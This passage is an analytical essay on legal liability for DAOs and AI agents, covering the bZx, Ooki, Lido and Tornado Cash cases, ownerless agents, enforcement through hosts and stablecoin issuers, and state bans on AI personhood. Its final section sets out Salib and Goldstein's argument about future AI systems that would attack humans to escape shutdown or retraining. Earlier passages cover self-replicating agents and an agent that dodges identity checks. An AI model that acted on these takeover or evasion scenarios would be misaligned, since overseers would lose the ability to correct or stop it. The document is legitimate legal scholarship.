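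The judgment imposed a penalty of $643,542 and permanent trading and registration bans. In *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, McGinley (2023) called it a "sweeping victory". It is a weaker precedent than that suggests because no defendant contested the facts, though the outside groups did argue the law. The order also covered companies that hosted the DAO's website or registered its domain name. This part was probably easier to enforce than the penalty, because such companies have addresses and tend to obey courts. But smart contracts can keep running after their website disappears.

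The CFTC had defined the association as the holders who voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this definition punished people for taking part. A holder who wanted to improve the platform's compliance would have to vote for the change and thereby join the group that was breaking the law.

### The investors behind Lido

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in spring 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido on behalf of himself and other buyers, arguing that the tokens were securities it should have registered. One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus, another lived on the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so Samuels also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

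Lido didn't respond to the lawsuit. A company called Dolphin CL appeared instead, without claiming any connection to Lido, and argued that Lido was only autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024, reasoning that Lido had a treasury, votes and employees, and that its alleged acts were "the actions of an entity run by people".

He then considered what each firm had done:

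- Paradigm bought 10% of the tokens, and one account credited it with guiding Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly spent $25 million, then used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself.
- Robot Ventures bought tokens, but the complaint didn't allege that it had helped run anything.

Chhabria dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures and held that the other three were plausibly partners. He left open whether the partnership included only the founders or everyone who held a token.

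The investors later tried to move the dispute to private arbitration. The court refused in September 2025 because they had already spent months litigating, according to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025). The following month, in a separate case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2025) refused a similar request from AH Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company. These rulings keep the claims in open court but don't decide who the partners are.

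The three cases drew the boundary of the group in different places:

| Token holder | bZx | Ooki | Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a few tokens and never votes | Included | Not included | Not on Samuels's theory, but left open |
| Owns a few tokens and votes | Included | Included | Left open |
| Owns a large stake and helps run the DAO | Included | Included | Included |

DL News reported that critics of the Lido ruling complained that any participation, "even posting in a forum", might now create liability. Others replied that the reaction was overblown because the case was at an early stage. The dismissal of Robot Ventures supports the second view, since buying tokens wasn't enough to make it liable. Still, a small holder who votes can't be sure of avoiding liability, and the bZx ruling would cover that holder.

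### Registering after all

A DAO can avoid this uncertainty by becoming a legal person. JD Supra mentions DAO statutes in Wyoming and Utah. Wyoming has two, which suit different groups.

Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company. The DAO must have at least one member and a registered agent in the state, a person or company that accepts legal papers, so plaintiffs don't have to serve it through a website chat box. As first passed, the law let founders choose management by members or by algorithm, but allowed an algorithm to manage only if people could update the smart contracts. It also dissolved any DAO that went a year without approving a proposal or taking any action.

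Wyoming's 2024 law created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It can own property and sue or be sued in its own name, and its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. It doesn't have to file formation papers, and it can put its rules and voting in smart contracts. It may run a profitable business but can't distribute the profits as dividends, though it can pay members reasonable sums for their work, including voting.

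Neither law requires the members to reveal their names to the public, and neither requires the DAO to hold a minimum amount of money. They replace unlimited liability with the limited kind, so a claimant gains a defendant that is easy to sue and loses the right to pursue its members. If bZx had been a DUNA, the nineteen customers could have claimed against its treasury but not against its investors merely as members. (Kistner could still have been liable for his own negligence.)

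In 2022, the Marshall Islands passed a law similar to Wyoming's first DAO law. It requires more information about the people involved, including the identity of anyone with a quarter or more of the votes. The identity requirement helps only when someone has that large a share, and an owner could hide such a share by dividing the tokens among several wallets.

These laws have attracted some large DAOs. In 2025 the token holders of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, voted to form a DUNA and set aside money for back taxes and legal defence. The threat of partnership liability probably helped persuade them, although being able to sign contracts and file tax returns as a group is also an advantage.

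### When only code is left

In February 2025 the federal appeals court in New York ruled the other way on Uniswap, holding that investors who lost money on tokens traded there couldn't treat the company behind the exchange as the tokens' seller under federal securities law. As Donoho explains, the distinction was between an exchange that stands between buyer and seller and a developer that only writes the code that automates their trades. Lido was different because it had allegedly promoted its own token and encouraged exchanges to list it.

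*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in November 2024, went further. It concerned Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A customer pays a standard amount, such as one ether, into a pool of identical deposits, then withdraws the same amount to a new wallet, using a mathematical proof that shows they made one of the deposits but not which one. People use mixers for ordinary privacy and for laundering stolen money. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

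Tornado Cash's developers set up its pools as smart contracts that they could change. In 2020 they ran a procedure with more than a thousand volunteers that permanently removed this power from everyone, including themselves. Six users argued that the Treasury couldn't sanction the unchangeable contracts, because the sanctions statute covers only "property" in which a foreign person has an interest.

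The trial judge sided with the Treasury. He found that the founders, the developers and a DAO formed an association, and treated the smart contracts as its property. The Fifth Circuit reversed his ruling, reasoning that property is something a person can own and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these pools, and North Korean hackers could go on using them despite the sanctions. The judges also rejected the claim that the code was a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties and there was no second party.

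This decision is narrow, covering one statute and only code that nobody can change. The judges accepted that their reading left a dangerous gap and told the government to take the problem to Congress. But the decision gives founders a reason to give up control completely, the same problem Kolt saw in liability based on control. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a Texas judge then barred the department from enforcing the original designation.

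### The developers of Tornado Cash

Prosecutors had more success against the people who built it. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. His lawyers argued that he couldn't control what the software did. The judges answered that it worked exactly as its makers had designed it, and that the makers were responsible for leaving out effective safeguards. Pertsev appealed.

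Another developer, Roman Storm, went on trial in New York in 2025. He couldn't control the pools, but prosecutors pointed to the website that most customers used to reach them. Storm and his colleagues ran that website and could have changed it. They had also profited from a Tornado Cash token. In August the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

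Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department wouldn't approve new charges of that licensing offence against developers whose software was truly decentralised and who had no control over customers' money. If that policy lasts, American developers will have less reason to worry about what they release.

Criminal courts could convict Pertsev and Storm for what they did, including before they gave up control, without having to identify an owner of the pools. But both men had worked under their own names, and convicting them did not stop the software or repay anyone whose money had passed through it.

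### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The DAO cases are limited evidence that courts can identify the people responsible, because the judges never had to unmask an anonymous wallet. Kistner had spoken on a public call, and the Lido investors had announced their purchases. Each claimant started with people who had already given their names, and the law of partnerships and associations then made attribution fairly easy. The investment firms also had money, which ordinary token holders may not. The effect on behaviour is mixed. Some DAOs registered, but the rulings also give token holders a reason not to vote, and *Van Loon* gives developers a reason to make dangerous software unchangeable.

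An AI agent with a single operator doesn't fit partnership law, since a partnership needs at least two persons. If a claimant can find the operator, ordinary contract and tort law is enough. If the agent is ownerless, calling it a partnership doesn't give the claimant a partner to sue. In the parts order, the freight agent left no forum posts, voting records or investors' announcements to search.

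Few AI agents resemble the Tornado Cash pools. A language model has to run on computers that someone pays for. An operator can usually change the agent's instructions or switch it off, and whoever holds the keys to its wallet can keep others out of it. The reasoning in *Van Loon* therefore shouldn't protect most AI agents.

The comparison is hardest where a DAO lets an AI agent make its decisions. Suppose 500 people put money into a treasury, an agent invests it, and they share the profits but never vote. They could argue that they were passive investors, because in the bZx case Judge Burns cited an older California decision that called taking part in management "virtually essential" to a partnership. A claimant could reply that California presumes anyone who receives a share of a business's profits to be a partner, and that choosing the agent, or keeping the power to replace it, counts as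 management. The claimant's argument seems stronger while the investors keep that power. If they gave it up, judges would have to rely on profit sharing alone.

A lawsuit filed in New York in April 2026 came close to this situation. The defendants included AI16Z DAO, Eliza Labs and its founder Shaw Walters, according to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The project had advertised an AI agent that invested on its own, but the complaint alleged that people had operated it by hand, Coinlive reported. In August, Walters announced that the team had used its remaining treasury and other available funds to settle, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). Because the case settled, no court tested the allegation or decided what the holders would have owed if the agent had been making the decisions.

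## AI agents with no identifiable owner

Eliza Labs had a founder who could announce a settlement. The central fear about AI agents is that one will trade with money of its own and have nobody like that behind it. As an argument, the fear goes like this:

1. An AI agent can control money without being a legal person.
2. People and other agents will deal with it.
3. No legal person answers for what it does.
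4. No court or company can reach its money or stop its running copies.
5. So it trades outside effective law.

The conclusion follows only if all the premises are true of the same agent at the same time. No documented agent seems to have met all of them at once, but some agents have met some of them.

### Who holds the keys and who runs the servers

A bank won't open an account for a program, but a program that has the key to a wallet can spend the money in it. Hoppe, a lawyer, explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (2026) that an AI system can manage assets but can't own them. The money in an agent's wallet therefore belongs to some legal person or to nobody.

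The best objection to the first premise is that agents rarely have sole control. Google Cloud says the practicality of AI agents that use blockchains depends on "who hosts the agent, and who holds the private key". Both questions apply to the agents that have become famous for having money.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers then sent it a joke cryptocurrency that made the wallet worth more than a million dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, ran the software and chose which of its posts to publish. He also appears to have kept control of the wallet.

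Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an attempt to give up that kind of control. The developers ran an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's operator. The environment held the agent's email and Twitter passwords, which the developers say they never had access to. It can also hold a wallet's key. But whoever runs the machine can still switch it off.

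Spore.fun, which started in 2024, uses similar hardware for a whole population of agents. Hu and Fangting (2026) write in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that these agents have their own wallets, launch tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Somebody still owns the computers, although nobody can extract the keys. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that most projects of this kind depend on joke cryptocurrencies for income, so one change in a platform's policy could end it.

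Commercial wallets usually leave a person in charge. TON is a blockchain linked to the messaging service Telegram. Its documentation, *Agentic wallet contracts*, describes a wallet in which the agent's key controls the whole balance, but the owner can remove that key using a separate one.

In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that could fund itself, copy itself and adapt without human help. That could change. Blycha and colleagues cite research published by Anthropic in October 2026 indicating that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open research question how to detect and shut down such agents when no single party has the power to do it.

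### Who would deal with it

A good objection to the second premise is that a careful business wouldn't pay a stranger it can't identify, and that banks and card networks mostly won't allow it to. But this applies much more to buyers than to sellers, because a seller that is paid first has little reason to care who the customer is. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for computing time and access to AI models, as well as a website, RentAHuman, where agents can hire people for physical tasks.

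An ownerless agent should therefore find it easier to buy than to sell. It could probably sell data at a few cents a request, because the buyer risks little on each payment. Freight at $5,000 is harder to sell, and the manufacturer's agent was careless to pay for it in advance.

### Hidden, dead and missing owners

Seán Boddy and co-authors distinguish agents whose principal is obscured from agents that have no principal, and find the second group more worrying (abstract in *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). That group can usefully be divided into agents whose owner has died or been dissolved and agents that never had an owner.

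A hidden owner is probably the most common case, since most people who launch a money-making agent want the profits. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes an owner who deliberately makes an agent untraceable so that it looks like an independent business. The owner avoids tax and lawsuits while secretly collecting the profits. This is legally the simplest case because the owner is as liable as any other deployer, and the claimant's only extra problem is identifying them. Since the profits have to reach the owner, investigators can try to trace the payments.

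Hu and Fangting consider owners who die, lose their keys or belong to a DAO whose members stop participating. The blockchain does not record these events, and the agent keeps trading. In law, a dead person's property goes to their estate, and a dissolved British company's property goes to the Crown, which can refuse anything that is more trouble than it is worth. But the heirs may not know that the agent exists, and they may have no key to stop it. Heirs who found out and let it run could be liable for their own carelessness.

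Hu and Fangting's work is design fiction, and they give no real case of an agent that outlived its owner. They imagine a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They then imagine ways to get around it. In one, thieves forge a death certificate to inherit a living person's agents. In another, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks for it, invents a human heir and in effect inherits itself. The details are far-fetched, but the scenario resembles the use of hired directors to satisfy company law on paper.

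Examples are hardest to find for agents that never had an owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that if one agent creates another without instructions to do so, nobody owns the second. Fagan disagrees, arguing that every chain of software starts with a human. He relies on accession, the doctrine that the owner of a thing also owns whatever is closely connected to it, such as a cow's calf. In his example, a company tells an agent to make a profit, and the agent sets up a second business without the company's knowledge. Fagan would give the company the profits of that business, and he thinks strict liability could also make the company pay for the harm the business causes.

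Fagan's reasoning works better for profits than for debts. He argues that companies will invest less in useful agents if they can't keep what those agents produce. That gives a court no reason to impose ownership on a company that would rather disown an agent with nothing but debts. A better reason to impose it is that the company wrote the instruction and could have stopped its agent from creating others. Regulators seem to take a similar view. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

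The third premise is usually false in law, because somebody launched the agent, and that person or their estate can be liable for launching it carelessly. But the premise is often true in practice, when nobody can find that person.

### Where the law can still act

An AI agent whose owner can't be found still needs computers to run on and a way to spend its money. Courts have had some success acting against the companies that provide these services, mostly in cases about human criminals who had hidden themselves well.

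In 2011 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent enormous amounts of spam, as "John Does". A court let Microsoft seize their control servers from hosting firms in several American cities, and the spam stopped. An AI agent that runs on one server is vulnerable in the same way. Qu and colleagues note that shutting down the server stops the agent however much money it has. If the agent has copies with other hosts, the hosts would have to remove them faster than it makes new ones. Qu and colleagues expect control by hosting firms and governments to make self-funding agents rarer but not to eliminate them.

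Exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can supply a customer's name, which hosts often can't. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, an English case from 2019, hackers had locked a Canadian insurance company's files, and the company's own insurer had paid them $950,000 in bitcoin. Investigators traced most of the bitcoin to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The High Court held that bitcoin is property, froze the bitcoin in the account and ordered Bitfinex to disclose what it knew about the account's holder. A hidden owner who wants to spend an agent's profits in a shop will probably need an exchange, but an agent that spends cryptocurrency only on computing time may never use one.

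The main stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet. In 2022 an unidentified thief took about $8 million from LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange in Liechtenstein. A New York court allowed LCX's lawyers to serve papers by sending the thief's wallet a token with a link to them, and about $1.3 million of the stablecoin USDC was frozen there. This is probably the most useful precedent for an ownerless agent, because the freeze didn't require knowing who the thief was. But most of the money was out of reach. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them, and an agent can exchange stablecoins for either in minutes.

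Courts can also act against property itself. American prosecutors bring forfeiture cases in which the defendant is a sum of money, so the case can go ahead even if no owner appears. *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* involved about $1 billion in bitcoin that a hacker had taken from Silk Road, an illegal online market. The government got the bitcoin in 2020 because it had identified the hacker, who agreed to hand it over. A court can change who owns a bitcoin but can't produce the key needed to move it. Forfeiture orders work much better on stablecoins, where the issuer can carry them out. Qu and colleagues favour attaching legal obligations to an agent's funds in this way, while keeping the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable too.

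That leaves the rules on abandoned property. A 2025 California law requires companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers to eventually turn it over to the state if the owner has been out of contact for three years. The law covers only cryptocurrency in a company's custody, and an agent that has its own key doesn't need a custodian. No court appears to have applied any such rule to an AI agent.

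Fagan proposes rules for assigning ownership of AI agents that can't be traced to an owner. If the agent is on a company's private server, the company would own it and could turn off the machine even if it couldn't read the code. If the agent is on a rented cloud server, the first person to gain access to the decrypted code would own it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal by catching it. If gaining access would cost more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty. Breaking into the agent might currently be a crime under anti-hacking law, but Fagan thinks legislators could change that law.

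The proposal leaves out the agent's victims. Suppose an agent has $20,000 in its wallet and owes $50,000 to people it has cheated, and catching it costs $5,000. If the finder keeps the money free of debts, the finder makes $15,000 and the victims get nothing. If the finder also takes on the debts, the finder loses $35,000, so nobody will try. Maritime salvage law suggests a compromise, since a ship's rescuer receives a reward rather than the ship. With a reward of $6,000, the finder would make $1,000 and the victims would share $14,000, or 28 cents for each dollar they lost.

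The fourth premise therefore depends on what the agent owns and where it runs. It is false for an agent that keeps stablecoins and rents one server, but it would be close to true for one that keeps bitcoin, has copies in several countries and never needs ordinary money.

### An agent that cannot sue

An agent with no identifiable owner also can't use the courts to recover its losses. Suppose the freight agent is honest and pays a haulage firm $4,000 to collect the parts, and the firm keeps the money and sends no lorry. If the agent had a deployer, the deployer could sue, because the contract would be the deployer's. The agent can't sue for itself, because American federal rules on who may bring a case cover individuals, corporations and certain other bodies such as partnerships, and software is none of these.

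The nearest comparison may be *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), in which an animal rights group sued on behalf of a macaque that had taken photographs of itself with a photographer's camera. The Ninth Circuit held that the macaque couldn't sue for copyright infringement, because Congress hadn't said that animals could. A court would very likely require the same clear permission from Congress before letting an AI agent sue. Fagan calls the idea of an agent suing a company that seized it "fanciful if not procedurally impossible".

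A hidden owner could solve the problem by coming forward, since the law generally lets people enforce contracts made on their behalf without naming them. But then the haulage firm and anyone else with a complaint would know whom to sue, so an owner who has cheated people will usually prefer to lose the $4,000. If the owner is dead, an executor who knew about the deal could sue. If there never was an owner, there may be no contract, because a contract needs two parties.

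The haulage firm can therefore cheat an ownerless agent at little risk. Someone who empties its wallet might be equally safe if the money belongs to nobody, since taking abandoned property isn't theft. So the agent has its own reasons to choose carefully whom it deals with, and to require either payment in advance, as the freight agent did, or some way to enforce a deal without a court.

### Trading without courts

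People in some trades have long settled disputes without courts. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in 1992 how New York's diamond dealers did so within their own club, which told diamond exchanges around the world about members who didn't pay. The threat of being reported worked because a dealer couldn't easily come back under a new name. An AI agent can get a new wallet address in a moment, so its trading partners need other protection.

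One option is escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Anonymous sellers of illegal drugs relied on it, so it can work without anyone being identified, but the parties have to trust whoever holds the money. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, one of the largest drug markets, disappeared with about $12 million they were holding for customers.

A smart contract can hold the money instead, which removes the temptation. For the freight it might work like this:

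1. The manufacturer's agent pays $5,000 into the smart contract, with a deadline seven days away.
2. The freight agent books a lorry.
3. An inspector at the manufacturer's factory checks the parts and signs a digital receipt.
4. The smart contract pays the freight agent when it receives the signature. If the deadline passes without one, it refunds the manufacturer.

The receipt is the weak point because a manufacturer that employs the inspector can take the parts and withhold the signature, and the freight agent can offer an independent inspector a bribe. Digital goods are easier to handle. Code can check that a file is the one the seller promised and exchange it for the money in a single step, although it can't easily check the file's quality.

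Reputation helps when the same traders expect to deal again. Hu and Fangting mention ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents an identity and a record of reviews that they can take from one service to another. Whether a good record deters an agent from cheating depends on how much the record costs to replace. Say the freight agent makes $500 profit on an honest job and $5,000 by taking the money and doing nothing. If it can build a new record for less than the $4,500 difference, it profits by cheating. Operators already send money in circles between their own wallets on x402, and they could presumably use those wallets to give their agents good reviews.

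Agents could also post collateral that they lose if they misbehave. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes using cryptocurrency for this, though the agents' human sponsors would remain liable at first. Someone would still have to decide which claims for damage are genuine, and the collateral might be much smaller than the damage.

All of these arrangements protect people who chose to deal with the agent but do little for anyone else. Suppose the freight agent gets its low prices by breaking into a haulage firm's booking system and stealing slots. The parts arrive, the smart contract pays and the manufacturer leaves a good review. The haulage firm has no escrow to claim from, and neither does a bystander injured by a defective part or a customer who overpays because two agents have kept prices high. Even the buyer is unprotected against a defect that appears after the payment is released. Tort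 and competition law exist largely for such cases, but they require a defendant.

### The vanished freight agent

A few days after paying, the manufacturer discovers that no lorry is coming. Its best first step is to check whether the $5,000 is still in the freight agent's wallet.

If the owner has died or there never was one, the stablecoins may still be in the wallet. The manufacturer could sue an unknown defendant, as LCX did, and ask the court to order the issuer to freeze them. Probably nobody would contest the claim. A freeze only stops the tokens from moving, so the manufacturer would then need the issuer's help to get the money back. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, can destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else.

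A hidden owner has probably moved the money already. If it went to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court could order the exchange to name the owner, and the case would become an ordinary claim for breach of contract or fraud. If the owner converted it to bitcoin and kept it away from exchanges, the manufacturer can't freeze the money or identify anyone to sue.

The cost would probably stop the manufacturer before any of this did. If the tracing and court orders cost $20,000, no sensible company would spend that to recover $5,000. Fifty victims of the same agent would have $250,000 at stake between them and might well sue together if they could find each other. That would be hard if the owner used a new wallet for each theft.

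## Whether AI agents should be legal persons

If the freight agent were a legal person, the manufacturer could sue it without first finding an owner. An honest freight agent could also sue a haulage firm that kept the agent's $4,000. Some scholars want to give AI agents legal capacities for reasons like these. American state legislators have mostly opposed this, and at least four states now forbid it.

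### A bundle of capacities

"Legal person" usually means anything with at least one legal right or duty. Davis uses this definition in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, on behalf of the Nonhuman Rights Project (NhRP), an American group that brings lawsuits for animals. The definition is broad. Davis's example is Utah's pet trust statute, which treats a pet like a legal person only to ensure that money set aside for its care is spent on that care.

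Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher, rejects that definition in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). Laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet lawyers don't regard a dog as a legal person. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of capacities that usually come together but that a legislature can separate. An entity doesn't need all of them to count as a legal person. Some are passive, such as owning property, and newborns have these. Others are active, such as making contracts and answering for wrongs, and people acquire them as they grow up.

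For an agent that trades, five capacities matter most, and existing law grants them in different combinations:

| | Own property | Make contracts | Sue | Be sued | Be punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By fines or dissolution |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Yes | Through its guardians | Through its guardians | Yes | In principle |
| Ship, in American maritime law | No | No | No | Yes, up to its value | By forfeiture |
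| AI agent today | No | No | No | No | No |

A fuel company that hasn't been paid for fuel it supplied to a foreign ship can sue the ship itself, asking a court to arrest it in port and, if nobody pays, to sell it. This helps because the owner may be abroad or unknown while the ship is in the harbour. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to settle a long dispute with the Māori tribes who live along it. The tribes and the government each appoint a guardian to act for the river. Companies have nearly all the rights and duties of a legal person, for commercial reasons. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that it's "convenient" to treat a corporation as a person for making contracts and owning property.

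Legal personhood is separate from moral status, meaning whether something's own welfare matters. Ships and rivers can have legal capacities whether or not they have feelings, and legislatures have sometimes ignored moral status completely. American slave states denied enslaved people almost every capacity in the table but still tried and punished them for crimes.

### Europe's electronic persons

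The European Parliament took up the idea in a resolution on robotics, which it passed in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution wasn't binding, and Parliament presented the new status as a long-term option alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

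In 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter opposing the European Parliament's idea of legal personhood for robots. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that companies were a poor model, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. Bayern's LLC without members is an attempt to remove those human beings. The Commission never proposed the new status. By October 2020 Parliament wanted any change to the liability rules to start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU later extended product liability to software.

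### The American bans

Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and several other categories.

AI was a minor part of the debate in Utah. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* describes campaigners who hoped that personhood could help get water to the Great Salt Lake. Davis adds that the bill's author cited NhRP's New York lawsuit on behalf of an elephant named Happy. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven categories. Washington's bill followed a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights.

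Later bills deal more directly with AI. A Tennessee law excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and every other machine from the definition of "person" in the state code. It passed the House by 93 votes to 2 and the Senate by 26 to 6, and FastDemocracy records it as Public Chapter 781 of April 2026. Governor Bill Lee signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), and the law firm Orrick gives 23 April as its effective date. The sponsors' reasons include companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

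Bills in three other states have made less progress:

- *Oklahoma.* The House voted 94 to 2 for a ban in March 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring it back, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).
- *Ohio.* The last committee hearing listed in Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* took place on 13 November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline.
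- *Kentucky.* Representative Adrielle Camuel put forward a proposal in September 2026, as James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported. Besides denying AI personhood, it would stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI to commit the crime, according to Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

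Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that these laws settle the question permanently and don't distinguish current systems from future ones. He suggests that a ban should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it. A legislature can repeal its own statute, so the laws aren't permanent, but Rost has a better case against the Ohio and Missouri bills, which also declare that AI isn't sentient. Legislators can make companies pay for their software's mistakes without taking a position on machine consciousness.

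Only Utah's ban seems to have reached a court. NhRP sued in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had taken over the judges' job of developing the common law, the rules that courts build up case by case (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). Utah moved to dismiss, arguing that NhRP lacks standing because it has no injury that entitles it to sue, and that it wants the court to make policy (State of Utah, 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled. The post *Utah Court Case Over State Law Regarding “Personhood” for Nonhuman Intelligences* calls this the first substantial court battle over personhood for AI models, although the plaintiffs care mainly about animals.

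### What a ban changes for the parts order

A ban barely affects the contract for the 10,000 parts. Under UETA the parties are the two companies, not their agents, so a Tennessee manufacturer's order is as binding as it was before April 2026. The ban also doesn't help decide who bears the loss from a misplaced decimal point or a broken part.

It also doesn't affect Bayern's companies, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only controls it. It confirms that an ownerless agent doesn't own the $5,000 in its wallet, but it doesn't settle who does.

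A ban stops claimants from persuading state judges to extend personhood to AI agents bit by bit. If another country made AI agents legal persons, Utah's ban would also stop a Utah court from recognising one as a party to a contract, although American courts routinely recognise foreign companies.

Broad definitions of personhood could also block more modest reforms. Utah's law defines personhood as having any legal right or duty, according to a Nonhuman Rights Project press release (2024). Under that definition, a court might be recognising the freight agent as a person if it let the manufacturer sue the agent as if it were a ship. A regulator might be doing the same if it imposed a duty directly on an agent.

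Ohio's bill would change much more. Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes its aim as ending "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence. The state's legislative lawyer Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, sets out the details:

- An AI system couldn't own anything. Its assets would be attributed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.
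- An AI system couldn't be an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint one would be void.
- The user or owner would be responsible for harm that the system caused, directly or indirectly, even through misuse.
- A claimant could pursue a parent company that had intentionally left an AI subsidiary with too little money in order to avoid paying damages.

These rules address problems that the other bans ignore, but they leave gaps. The developer, the deployer and the operator may be three different companies, and it isn't clear which of them would own the agent's money. An owner could form the company in another state to escape the rule on managers. Proving that someone underfunded a company on purpose may be about as hard as piercing the corporate veil is now.

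### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the most ambitious case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Their argument concerns future AI systems that are highly capable and pursue long-term goals people don't share. Under present law such a system is property, so its owner can switch it off, retrain it or take whatever it has earned. The system can't make an enforceable promise or rely on anyone else's.

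Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives each side a reason to strike first, and they model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it so that it loses its goals. For the AI, it means taking power away from humans. The table uses made-up numbers to show the structure, with the humans' payoff first in each pair:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
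|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against switching AI systems off would solve this. Such a law would burden humans and give them nothing in return, so AI systems would have reason to expect humans to break it. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue are different because both sides gain from them. Each trade also gives both sides a reason to keep trading, and therefore a reason not to attack, because an attack would end the trading.

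Suppose trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from lasting peace, so the top left cell becomes 6, 6. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. But attacking is still better against a partner that is about to attack. With these numbers, a side does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so too. The rights make peace possible, but each side must still trust the other enough to choose it.

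A harder problem is that the numbers would change as the AI became more capable. If a successful attack came to be worth 10 to the AI, trade worth 6 wouldn't restrain it. Property rights might speed this up, since the AI could use its earnings to buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at every job gains by leaving some of the work to others. An AI with limited computing power would do best to save it for its most valuable tasks and pay humans to do the rest. That shows why the AI would be better off trading with humans than having no dealings with them, but not why it would be better off trading than taking what they have.

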